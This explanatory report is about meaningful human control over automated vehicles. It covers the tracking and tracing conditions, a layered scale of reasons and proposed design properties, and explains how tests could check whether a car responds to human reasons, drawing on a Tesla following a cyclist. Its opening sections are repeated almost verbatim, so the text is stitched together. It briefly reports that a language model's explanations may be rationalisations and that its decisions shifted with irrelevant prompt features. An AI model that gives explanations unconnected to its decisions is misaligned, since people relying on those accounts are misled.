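# Testing whether automated vehicles respond to human reasons and behave reasonably

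## What meaningful human control asks of an automated vehicle

Meaningful human control is a requirement for machines that act without a person directing each move. The machine's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and at least one person should be able to answer for that behaviour. The idea began in arguments about weapons. Since about 2018, researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have worked out what it would mean for cars and, more recently, how one might test for it.

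This research keeps returning to a short online video of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, the company's driving software, behind a cyclist on a fairly narrow two-way road. The other lane is empty, but double solid yellow lines make it illegal to cross into it. The Tesla follows the cyclist for an extended period, according to *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026). A human driver crosses the lines and passes. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) is unclear about who this driver was. It puts the driver ahead of the Tesla in one place, but in another it says that a human driver "intervenes", which might mean that the person in the Tesla took over. In both versions, someone at the scene judged it sensible to pass.

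The Tesla in the video stays behind a cyclist for a long stretch. It hurts nobody and breaks no law, but its behaviour still looks wrong to many people. Cyclists find it uncomfortable to have a car behind them for that long, and the person in the car loses time for no visible benefit. A clear majority of the experts consulted on the case recommended overtaking. Suryana (2026), in the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, groups this with other behaviours that are technically safe but unreasonable, such as braking while the car in front is still far away, leaving gaps so large that they disrupt traffic, and holding exactly to the limit on a motorway where everyone else drives faster.

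The software still has reason to respect the lines. In a 2025 investigation of the same Tesla product, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA listed 18 complaints, two media reports and two incident reports about cars that had strayed into opposing lanes, some of them across double yellow markings. People seem to want a car that gives the lines heavy weight but also takes into account the empty lane, the cyclist and the passenger's time, which is harder to specify.

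### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Critics worried that such weapons might be unable to tell combatants from civilians, and that leaving a machine in charge of life and death might be wrong however good the machine is. They also worried that there might be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The campaign group Article 36 condensed these worries into the principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

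Control has to be "meaningful" because keeping a human operator somewhere in the chain of decisions came to look like too loose a requirement. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) explain why in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. The operator sees only what the system displays, has very little time, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. In the extreme case, the operator pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on, and is "in the loop" without any real control.

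Although the principle of meaningful human control had caught on, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, and so could not derive laws or design guidelines from it. Appointing someone to take the blame would not help. Some kinds of liability require only a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming a person who had none of these would be unfair and hard for courts to enforce.

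Their theory borrows from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that an action can have ordinary causes and still be the agent's responsibility, whereas one old view holds that responsibility requires a special power to escape ordinary causation. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that responsibility depends on "guidance control". Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. If responsibility doesn't require a special human power, then handing a decision to a machine does not automatically remove the person's responsibility, and one can ask which connections between person and machine have to stay in place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven named two, tracking and tracing.

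### Tracking and tracing

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A reason here is a consideration that counts for or against a manoeuvre, such as a cyclist's safety, a traffic rule or an appointment. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature but not with humidity alone. Likewise, the vehicle's behaviour should change when a relevant reason changes, but not when only irrelevant things change. The Tesla clip alone therefore cannot show whether the car tracks anything, because it shows the car under only one set of conditions. Tests of tracking have to show how the car would behave under others, such as with no lines on the road or with a passenger in a hurry.

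The view of whose reasons matter has changed. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote of the moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy the system, along with the relevant facts of its environment. Read strictly, that excludes the cyclist, or includes the cyclist only as a fact about the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, extended the range of possible controllers to policy-makers and society as a whole. They also observed that signs, traffic lights and road markings convey the intentions of the people who put them there, so a car that responds to a solid line is indirectly responding to somebody's reason. Later work on cars explicitly lists cyclists and pedestrians. The example depends on this broader view, because counting only Tesla's and the driver's reasons would exclude much of what seems wrong in the video.

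Tracing is the condition that the behaviour can be linked to at least one person, involved in designing or using the system, who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. The same person or group must have both kinds of understanding. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how the two are split between manufacturer and driver in cars that a human and a computer take turns to drive. The manufacturer knows the limits of the software, and perhaps also the limits of human attention, but shifts the responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the car. Neither has both kinds of understanding, so an accident cannot be traced to anyone in particular.

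Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat the two conditions as criteria that a system meets to a greater or lesser extent, and other Delft researchers have built a scoring table, the evaluation cascade, for grading tracing. In one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, Suryana claims that the sentence "This system is fully under meaningful human control" will never be heard. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that lawyers still find the concept vague. Philosophers dispute whether "the relevant reasons" refers to anything definite enough to track.

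### Ordering the reasons

Even on a dull stretch of road, many reasons bear on how a vehicle should drive, and a designer needs a way to sort them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from a model published in 1985 by the traffic psychologist John Michon, which divides driving into three layers, each constraining the one below it. Strategic planning covers the whole trip, such as where to go and by which route. Tactical manoeuvring covers interactions with nearby traffic, such as overtaking, merging and giving way. Operational control is the steering and braking itself.

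As a theory of control, Michon's model is easy to satisfy. A car that takes its passenger to the right address responds to a human plan, so by that measure the passenger is in control, even if they understand or influence little of what happens on the way. The model also applies equally well when the controller is software, which is a problem if the aim is to find someone responsible.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio kept the layers and rebuilt them as a scale of reasons. They took the ordering principle from the philosophy of action, which distinguishes proximal intentions, about what to do now, from distal ones, about what to do later. At the proximal end of their scale are reasons that bear directly on the next movement of the car: steer now, brake now. Further out come manoeuvres, then plans for the trip, and at the distal end values and social rules, which lie far from the movement in time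 and space and cover much more than one movement. This outermost region has no counterpart in Michon's three layers. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, treat it as a fourth level, moral or normative, and use all four to sort what experts told them in interviews. They also gave the passenger in the cyclist scene an important meeting to reach. Sorted in the same way, the people in the scene come out roughly like this:

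| Person | Reason in the cyclist case | Level | Distance from the car's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | Cars should not cross double solid lines, for safety | Moral or normative | Most distal |
| Passenger | Reach the meeting on time | Strategic | Distal |
| Cyclist | Enough room during a pass; no car close behind for long | Tactical | Fairly proximal |
| Supervising driver | Steer or brake now | Operational | Most proximal |

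Some reasons fit more than one level. The principle that cars should spare vulnerable people is both a moral and a tactical reason, and a passenger who dislikes hard braking has a tactical reason as well as a strategic one. Because of such overlaps, a single statement in the interview study could fall under several levels.

More importantly, the scale shows where a reason enters but does not imply that distal reasons should outweigh proximal ones, or the reverse. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) say in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that it is mostly up to society to decide which people and which reasons a system should respond to, and that nobody can or should standardise the answer once and for all.

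The scale does describe the Tesla's behaviour more precisely. The car responded to the most distal reason in the scene, and the reasons closer to the manoeuvre made no visible difference. It may not have responded even to that distal reason, since a car could obey a lane marking without serving the reason for it. The companion paper by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, gives the policy-maker's reason as road safety, with compliance as the means to it. If the lines are there to prevent head-on collisions, an empty lane weakens the case for staying behind them but does not remove it. The car's sensors may not reach far enough to establish that the lane will stay empty, and a rule that everyone follows makes traffic predictable, which has some value even when no one is coming.

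### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are goals for engineers, with very little guidance on what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, tried to provide more guidance by proposing four properties that a system of humans and AI should have. The work appeared as a preprint in 2021 and later in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The properties came from structured brainstorming, not experiments, so they are proposals about what would help.

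The proposal begins with a moral operating domain. Car makers already define an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and traffic in which a driving system can work. The moral operating domain adds what the system ought to do. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but ordinary morality limits it to nails. For a car, the domain would list reasons such as avoiding accidents, saving travel time and giving older people more independence, along with the tensions between them. Designers would have to settle in advance and in writing questions such as whether crossing a solid line to relieve a cyclist falls inside the domain. The group concedes that the edges will stay blurred, because people disagree and moral considerations are hard to measure, so they want humans, not the software, to decide when the system may step outside the domain.

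Next, the humans and the software need compatible representations of each other and of the situation. A mismatch is dangerous when the driver believes the car is in control while the software treats the driver as in control. Designers also have to decide whether the car needs to represent only a pedestrian's position and movement, or also their age, goals and intentions. In the cyclist's case, a planner that represents only position and speed leaves out the discomfort of having a car behind one's back wheel for half a minute.

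The third property is that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. The driver of an automated car may have full authority to take the wheel at any time, but that authority is not enough if the driver is unable to control the car because the alarm sounded at the last second or months of inactivity have dulled the driver's skill.

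Finally, the software's actions should link explicitly to humans who are aware of their moral responsibility. A person who makes a morally weighty decision should know it at the time. An engineer who writes "never cross a solid line" into the planner is also deciding that some cyclists will have a car behind them for a long time, and should realise this. Anyone who later investigates the vehicle's behaviour should be able to find that decision and the person who made it, which means keeping records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more than tracing did in 2018, but they think it is necessary because without such links nobody could check whether tracing holds.

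### Control when nobody is steering

How these demands apply to particular people depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the human counts as the driver and must supervise whatever the software is doing. From Level 3, the human does not count as driving while the system is engaged, although at Level 3 they must take over when the system prompts them to. This report's two main cases are partial automation (Level 2), in which the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises, and the driverless vehicle, in which no one on board has to supervise.

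## What meaningful human control asks of an automated vehicle

Meaningful human control is a requirement for machines that act without a person directing each move. The machine's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and at least one person should be able to answer for that behaviour. The idea began in arguments about weapons. Since about 2018, a group of researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, has worked out what it would mean for cars and, more recently, how one might test for it.

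This research keeps returning to a short online video of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, the company's driving software, behind a cyclist on a fairly narrow two-way road. The other lane is empty, but double solid yellow lines make it illegal to cross into it. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Tesla follows the cyclist for an extended period. A human driver crosses the lines and passes, though it is unclear which car this driver was in. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) puts the driver ahead of the Tesla in one passage, but in another describes a human driver who "intervenes", which might mean that the person in the Tesla took over. Either way, someone at the scene judged that passing was sensible.

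The Tesla causes no collision and breaks no traffic law, but its behaviour still looks wrong to many people. It stays behind the cyclist for a long stretch, which cyclists find uncomfortable, and the person in the car loses time for no visible benefit. Suryana and colleagues report that a clear majority of experts in automated driving recommended overtaking. Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), groups the case with other behaviours that are technically safe but seem unreasonable, such as braking while the car in front is still far away, leaving gaps so large that they disrupt traffic, and holding exactly to the speed limit on a highway where everyone else drives faster.

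The software should still not ignore the lines. In a 2025 investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA listed 18 complaints, two media reports and two incident reports alleging that cars running the software had entered opposing lanes or crossed double yellow markings. People seem to want something harder to specify, a car that gives the lines heavy weight but also takes into account the empty lane, the cyclist and the passenger's time.

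### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics worried that such weapons might be unable to tell combatants from civilians, that leaving a machine in charge of life and death might be wrong however good the machine is, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The campaign group Article 36 condensed these worries into the principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

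Human control is called "meaningful" to distinguish it from merely having a human operator somewhere in the chain of decisions. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) explains why that obvious remedy came to look too loose. The operator knows only what the system displays, has very little time, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. In the extreme case, an operator who is "in the loop" pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on, and has no real control.

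Although the principle caught on quickly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, and so did not know which laws or design guidelines to derive from it. Appointing someone to take the blame would not help. Some kinds of liability need only a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming a person who had none of these would be unfair and hard for courts to enforce.

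Their theory borrows from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that an action can have ordinary causes and still be the agent's responsibility, contrary to an old view that responsibility requires a special power to escape ordinary causation. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that responsibility depends on "guidance control". Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. If responsibility does not depend on a special human power, then handing a decision to a machine does not automatically remove it, and one can ask which connections between person and machine must be kept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven named two, tracking and tracing.

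### Tracking and tracing

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A reason here is a consideration that counts for or against a manoeuvre, such as a cyclist's safety, a traffic rule or an appointment. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and stay where it is if only the humidity changes. Likewise, the vehicle's behaviour should change when a relevant reason changes, but not in response to things that aren't reasons. The Tesla clip alone therefore cannot show whether the car tracks anything, because it shows the car's behaviour under only one set of conditions. A test would have to vary those conditions, for instance by running the car on the same road without the lines.

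The group of people whose reasons are considered relevant has widened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote of the moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy the system, along with the relevant facts of its environment. Read strictly, that leaves out the cyclist, or includes the cyclist only as a fact about the road. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) counted policy-makers and society as a whole among the possible controllers. They also observed that signs, traffic lights and traffic norms reflect the intentions of the people behind them, so a car that responds to a solid line is indirectly responding to somebody's reason. Later work on cars explicitly lists cyclists and pedestrians. The example depends on this wider group, because considering only Tesla's and the driver's reasons would miss much of what seems wrong in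 the video.

Tracing requires that the behaviour can be linked to at least one person, involved in designing or using the system, who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. The same person or group must have both kinds of understanding. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how the two are split between manufacturer and driver in cars that a human and a computer take turns to drive. The manufacturer knows the limits of the software, and perhaps also the limits of human attention, but shifts the responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the car, so neither of them meets the condition.

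Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat both conditions as matters of degree, and other Delft researchers have built a scoring table for tracing, called the evaluation cascade. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the sentence "This system is fully under meaningful human control". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept of meaningful human control remains vague and contested in law. Philosophers also dispute whether "the relevant reasons" refers to anything definite enough to track.

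### Ordering the reasons

Even a quiet stretch of road involves many reasons, and a designer needs a way to sort them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from a model that the traffic psychologist John Michon published in 1985. It divides driving into three layers. Strategic planning covers decisions about the whole trip, such as where to go and which route to take. Tactical manoeuvring covers responses to nearby traffic, such as overtaking, merging and giving way. Operational control is steering and braking. Each layer constrains the one below it.

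Taken as a theory of control, Michon's model is too easy to satisfy. A car that takes its passenger to the right address responds to a human plan, so by that standard the passenger is in control, however little they understand or influence what happens on the way. The model also applies equally well when the controller is software, which is a problem if the aim is to find someone responsible.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio kept the layers and rebuilt them as a scale of reasons. They took the ordering principle from the philosophy of action, which distinguishes proximal intentions, about what to do now, from distal ones, about what to do later. At the proximal end of their scale are reasons that bear directly on the next movement of the car: steer now, brake now. Further out come manoeuvres, then plans for the trip, and at the distal end values and social rules, which lie far from the movement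 in time and space and cover much more than one movement. This outermost region has no counterpart in Michon's three layers. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, treat it as a fourth level, moral or normative, and use all four to sort what experts told them in interviews. They also gave the passenger in the cyclist scene an important meeting to reach. Sorted in the same way, the people in the scene come out roughly like this:

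| Person | Reason in the cyclist case | Level | Distance from the car's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | Cars should not cross double solid lines, for safety | Moral or normative | Most distal |
| Passenger | Reach the meeting on time | Strategic | Distal |
| Cyclist | Enough room during a pass; no car close behind for long | Tactical | Fairly proximal |
| Supervising driver | Steer or brake now | Operational | Most proximal |

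Some reasons fit more than one level. The need to spare vulnerable people is both a moral and a tactical reason, and a passenger who dislikes hard braking has a tactical reason as well as a strategic one. The researchers in the interview study let a single statement count under several levels.

The scale shows where a reason enters, but it does not imply that a distal reason should outweigh a proximal one, or the reverse. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) say in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that which people and which reasons a system should respond to is mostly for society to decide, and that nobody can or should standardise the answer once and for all.

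The scale does help describe the Tesla's behaviour more precisely. The car responded to the most distal reason in the scene, and the reasons closer to the manoeuvre made no visible difference. It may not have responded even to the most distal one, since a car could obey a road marking without serving the reason for it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy-maker's reason as road safety, with compliance as the means to it. If the lines are there to prevent head-on collisions, an empty lane weakens the case for staying behind them but does not remove it. The car may not see far enough ahead to know that the lane will stay empty, and a rule that everyone follows makes traffic predictable, which is useful even when no one is coming.

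### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are goals for an engineer, but they give very little guidance on what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group that included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, tried to provide more guidance by proposing four properties that a system of humans and AI should have. They released the work as a preprint in 2021 and later published it in *AI and Ethics*. The properties came from structured brainstorming, not experiments, so they are proposals about what would help.

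The researchers first propose a moral operating domain. Car makers already define an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and traffic in which a driving system can work. The moral domain adds what the system ought to do. A hammer can serve as a weapon, for example, but ordinary morality limits its use to nails. For a car, the domain might contain reasons such as avoiding accidents, saving travel time and giving older people more independence, and these can conflict. Designers would have to settle explicitly and in advance questions such as whether the domain includes crossing a solid line to relieve a cyclist. The researchers concede that its boundaries will remain unclear, because people disagree and moral considerations are hard to measure. They therefore want humans, not the software, to decide when the system may go outside the domain.

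Next, the humans and the software need compatible representations of each other and of the situation. It is dangerous, for example, if the driver believes the car is in control while the software treats the driver as in control. Designers also have to decide whether the car needs to represent only a pedestrian's position and movement, or also their age, goals and intentions. A planner that represents only the cyclist's position and speed does not represent the discomfort of having a car behind their back wheel for half a minute.

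The third property concerns ability, authority and responsibility. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. The driver of an automated car may have full authority to take the wheel at any time, but that authority is not enough if the driver is unable to take control because the car sounds its alarm at the last second or because their skills have faded from long disuse.

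Finally, the software's actions should link explicitly to humans who are aware of their moral responsibility. The forward link requires that a person who makes a morally weighty decision knows at the time that they are making one. An engineer who writes "never cross a solid line" into the planner should realise that they are also deciding that some cyclists will have a car behind them for a long time. The backward link requires that anyone who later investigates the behaviour can find the decisions that led to it, which means keeping records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than tracing was in 2018, but think it is necessary because otherwise nobody could inspect whether tracing holds.

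### Control when nobody is steering

Who must meet these demands, and how, depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the human counts as the driver and must supervise all the time. At Level 2, called partial automation, the software steers, accelerates and brakes under that supervision. From Level 3, the human does not count as driving while the system is engaged, but at Level 3 they must take over when prompted. In a driverless vehicle, no one on board has to supervise.

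The Tesla in the video is only partially automated, which makes its behaviour harder to judge. Someone in the driver's seat was responsible for watching and could overtake at any moment. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe Level 1 and 2 systems as leaving tactical tasks such as overtaking to the human. By that description, the software did nothing wrong by staying put, because passing was the driver's job. But the description doesn't fit Tesla's software well, because the software makes turns and lane changes itself. The SAE level determines who has to watch, and a car can do much of its own manoeuvring and still need a human to watch it. People are notably poor at watching for long periods, so putting a named human in charge may be unreliable in practice, even though it looks like the clearest arrangement on paper.

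Santoni de Sio and colleagues emphasise whether a vehicle's behaviour varies with people's reasons, so they can count people who never touch a driverless vehicle as controlling it. On the classic engineering notion, control is a causal relation between what an operator does and what the machine does, so a driverless vehicle is not under human control. Suppose a driverless taxi passes a cyclist with a wide gap when the road ahead is clear, waits when it is not, and holds back for longer where solid lines mark a blind bend. Nobody is steering, yet what the taxi does depends on the reasons of the cyclist, the passenger and the rule-maker. By contrast, a human driver who squeezes past the same cyclist with a few centimetres to spare has control in the engineering sense, but the cyclist's reasons have no effect on how the car is driven.

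Human drivers may not be a very good model of tracking. In preliminary work, Santoni de Sio and colleagues found that drivers do not necessarily do what they intend, and they ask why an automated system should have to meet a condition that people fail. One answer is that a company that programs a car to cross the lines, or never to cross them, decides for every vehicle that runs the software, while a driver who crosses them makes one decision on one road.

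Tracing is harder to satisfy without a driver, because someone else has to fill the role. SINTEF's *Meaningful human control*, a white paper, names the candidates for an autonomous vehicle: the passenger, an employee in a control centre or, more indirectly, the programmer or designer. The theory doesn't require them to be the people whose reasons the car tracks, so a cyclist's reasons can shape what the car does without making the cyclist answerable for it.

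## What an evaluation would have to show

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked for more than a system that responds to moral reasons. By their 2018 definition, it should do so "demonstrably and verifiably". But "responsive to reasons" is too loose a phrase to test as it stands. A car could do the right thing by accident, or change its behaviour at the right moments because of something that merely tends to accompany the reason. Together with the word "reasonable", the phrase covers at least five claims, and a car can satisfy some of them without the others:

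- agreement: the manoeuvre is the one the reasons favour
- covariation: the manoeuvre changes in the right direction when a reason changes
- selectivity: the manoeuvre stays the same when only irrelevant things change
- causation: the reason itself makes the difference, not a cue that usually comes with it
- acceptance: the people concerned judge the manoeuvre reasonable

### Where the claims come from and what would refute them

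In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski describes tracking reasons as identifying the relevant ones, weighing them against each other and acting on the result. A car that does this should usually choose the right manoeuvre. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues measured agreement with experts by counting how often a model's choice matched the reference decision, the manoeuvre they recommend. If a car stays behind a cyclist when the reasons clearly favour passing, that is evidence against the claim that it tracks reasons.

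Often, though, the reasons do not clearly favour any one option. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but it would be odd to say that they are worth exactly the same. Some versions of the cyclist scene may be like this, for instance when the lane is clear for a fair distance but not a long one. A car that departs from the experts' majority in such a scene has not failed, because the reasons permit both manoeuvres. Kozlovski objects to calculating a winner by giving every reason a numerical weight, because this may invent a unit of measurement that doesn't exist. A tester who wants a clear result should therefore look for scenes in which the reasons rule a manoeuvre out, such as one with a lorry two seconds away in the other lane.

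Covariation and selectivity both come from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' comparison with a thermometer, and an instrument can have one without the other. Mercury stuck in its tube is unaffected by humidity, but it doesn't covary with temperature either. If the mercury rises with both heat and humidity, it covaries with temperature but is a bad thermometer because it isn't selective.

To test covariation on a car, one could shorten the gap to an oncoming vehicle step by step. The claim fails if the car pulls out regardless of the gap, or if it pulls out more readily as the gap shrinks. To test selectivity, one could change something that should not matter, such as the brand of a cyclist's bicycle. The colour of the cyclist's jacket would be a poor choice because it affects how well other drivers can see the cyclist. With language models, the irrelevant feature may have nothing to do with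 the road. The model in *CARE-Drive* overtook far less often when the researchers asked it for a shorter explanation. A car can fail a selectivity test, but it can never conclusively pass one because nobody can try every irrelevant feature.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate causation with another example, a person who accepts a new job only when the salary is higher. If better-paid jobs also tend to be more interesting, this person's CV will look like that of someone who follows their interests. To tell the difference, one would have to offer them a dull job with a high salary or a fascinating one with a low salary. Similarly, recordings of ordinary driving can support covariation, but establishing causation usually requires separating things that normally occur together. If the tester removes the reason but leaves the cue in place, and the car behaves as before, the causal claim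 fails.

Suryana and colleagues raise the issue of causation because a language model's explanation of its decision may be a rationalisation that had no part in producing that decision. They therefore check whether supplying the reasons changes what the model decides.

Suryana's dissertation opens with the practical worry that overly cautious, rigid or counter-intuitive driving undermines trust and public acceptance. The concern with acceptance comes from this worry, not from the philosophical theory. The claim of acceptance fails if the people concerned know what the car did and in what situation, and still call it unreasonable. These people include the cyclist, whom a survey of car owners would miss.

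### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Requiring a car's behaviour to covary with human reasons does not specify how much the car has to respond to them. The philosophers behind the tracking condition faced the same problem with people. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012), a chapter of their book on responsibility, separates receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is choosing in accordance with those reasons. It sets a stricter standard for receptivity than for reactivity.

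*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) illustrates receptivity and reactivity with examples. Eric is thinking of buying a Super Bowl ticket and recognises that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to. If he did not see higher prices, such as $1,001 or $2,000, as reasons too, we would conclude that he had not understood what was wrong with $1,000. Receptivity therefore requires a pattern of recognition that makes sense to an outsider who knows the person's beliefs and values. Reactivity requires much less. Marcia, who is depressed, fails to collect a friend from the airport although she knows she should. She would still have left her flat if it had been on fire, or if someone had credibly offered her a million dollars to go out. Fischer and Ravizza require only one such possible scenario, while the philosopher Michael McKenna thinks there should be more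 than one.

The ticket example translates easily into a road test. A car that waits for an oncoming vehicle five seconds away should also wait for one that is four, three or two seconds away. If it waits at five seconds but goes at three, the danger of a collision was probably not what made it wait at five. Fischer and Ravizza also keep the mechanism that produces the action fixed while they vary the circumstances. For a car, that presumably means running every version of the scene on the same software with the same settings.

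Their standard for reactivity, however, is far too low for a car. A car that ignored the cyclist in every situation but one would meet it. The standard is low because it is meant for deciding whether a person who did not act on a good reason is still responsible. Marcia can be responsible for failing her friend because she was able to respond and didn't. But people want to know whether a car will actually respond to the cyclist, and they can't infer that from its ability to respond in some remote scenario.

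In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) say that receptivity concerns thought and reactivity concerns action. They note that most writers do not attribute this kind of moral control to autonomous machines. A machine might still emulate it, and an evaluation can test that emulation without determining whether the car understands anything.

A tester who watches only the car's movements cannot tell whether it failed to recognise a human reason or recognised it and failed to react. A car that stays behind the cyclist may have no representation of the cyclist's discomfort, or it may represent the discomfort but give it almost no weight, and the two faults would need different repairs. One of the propositions Suryana defended with the dissertation is that tracking has to operate in every component of the vehicle's decision-making, from perception and prediction to evaluation and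 control. Engineers can inspect each component's inputs and outputs if the car has separate modules, but if a single network turns camera images directly into steering, they may have only the car's behaviour to examine.

### Three imaginary cars

Suppose each of three cars comes up behind the cyclist on the road with double solid lines, in separate tests. Car A always follows. Car B overtakes whenever the opposite lane is clear. Car C overtakes only when the lane is clear and another car is behind it. Suppose the reasons favour overtaking when the lane is clear and the cyclist has had a car close behind for half a minute, which is roughly what most of the experts thought. They favour following when a vehicle is approaching, and also when the cyclist is about to turn off, because crossing the lines would then gain almost nothing. There is another car behind the one being tested only in the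 scene where the cyclist is about to turn off.

| Scene | Reasons favour | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane clear, half a minute behind the cyclist | Overtaking | Follows | Overtakes | Follows |
| The same, with a vehicle approaching | Following | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Lane clear, cyclist about to turn off | Following | Follows | Overtakes | Follows |
| Lane clear, half a minute behind the cyclist, another car behind | Overtaking | Follows | Overtakes | Overtakes |

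Car A makes the right choice in two of the four scenes without responding to anything. It would follow the cyclist even on a road with no lines, though it may look like a law-abiding car. Cars B and C each make the right choice in three scenes, so a score based only on agreement would rank them equally.

The cars are not equals, because Car C gets the turning cyclist right only because nobody happens to be behind it. If another car were there, it would cross the lines to pass a cyclist who was about to leave the road. Kozlovski mentions a similar coincidence in hiring, where software rejects an applicant because of her skin colour and it later turns out that she had forged her diploma. The rejection was correct, but the forgery played no part in the software's decision.

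Car C overtakes a cyclist only when another car is behind it. In recordings of real traffic it might still look considerate, because the longer it follows a cyclist, the more likely another car is to catch up, so it will tend to overtake after long waits. A tester could separate the two factors by having car C follow the cyclist for several minutes on an otherwise empty road, and then repeating the test with another car behind it from the start. Car C would stay behind the cyclist in the first test and overtake in the second, showing that the cyclist's discomfort has no effect on it. The language model in *CARE-Drive* had a similar weakness, since a car behind made it more likely to overtake while the time spent following made no significant difference.

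| Claim | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | In 2 of 4 scenes | In 3 of 4 scenes | In 3 of 4 scenes, partly by luck |
| Covariation | No | With oncoming traffic, not with the cyclist's situation | With the car behind and, when there is one, with oncoming traffic |
| Selectivity | Yes, but only because it never changes | Yes | Only if the driver behind has a relevant reason |
| Causation | No reason makes a difference | Oncoming traffic does; the cyclist's discomfort does not | The car behind makes the difference, not the cyclist's discomfort |
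| Acceptance | Unknown until someone asks | Unknown until someone asks | Unknown until someone asks |

Car B does best, although its crude design gives the lines no weight when the lane is clear. Car C's result for selectivity depends on whether the driver behind, who is also losing time, is one of the relevant people. If so, that delay is a reason for car C to pass. If not, car C is changing its behaviour because of something irrelevant.

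### Being reasonable and seeming reasonable

A passenger who rides in car C on a busy afternoon will probably find it sensible. It passes the cyclist when the lane is clear, as car B does, so the ride would not reveal the difference between them. Covariation, selectivity and causation concern what the car would have done in other circumstances, which passengers don't see. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence for the other claims, even when it is sincere and nearly unanimous.

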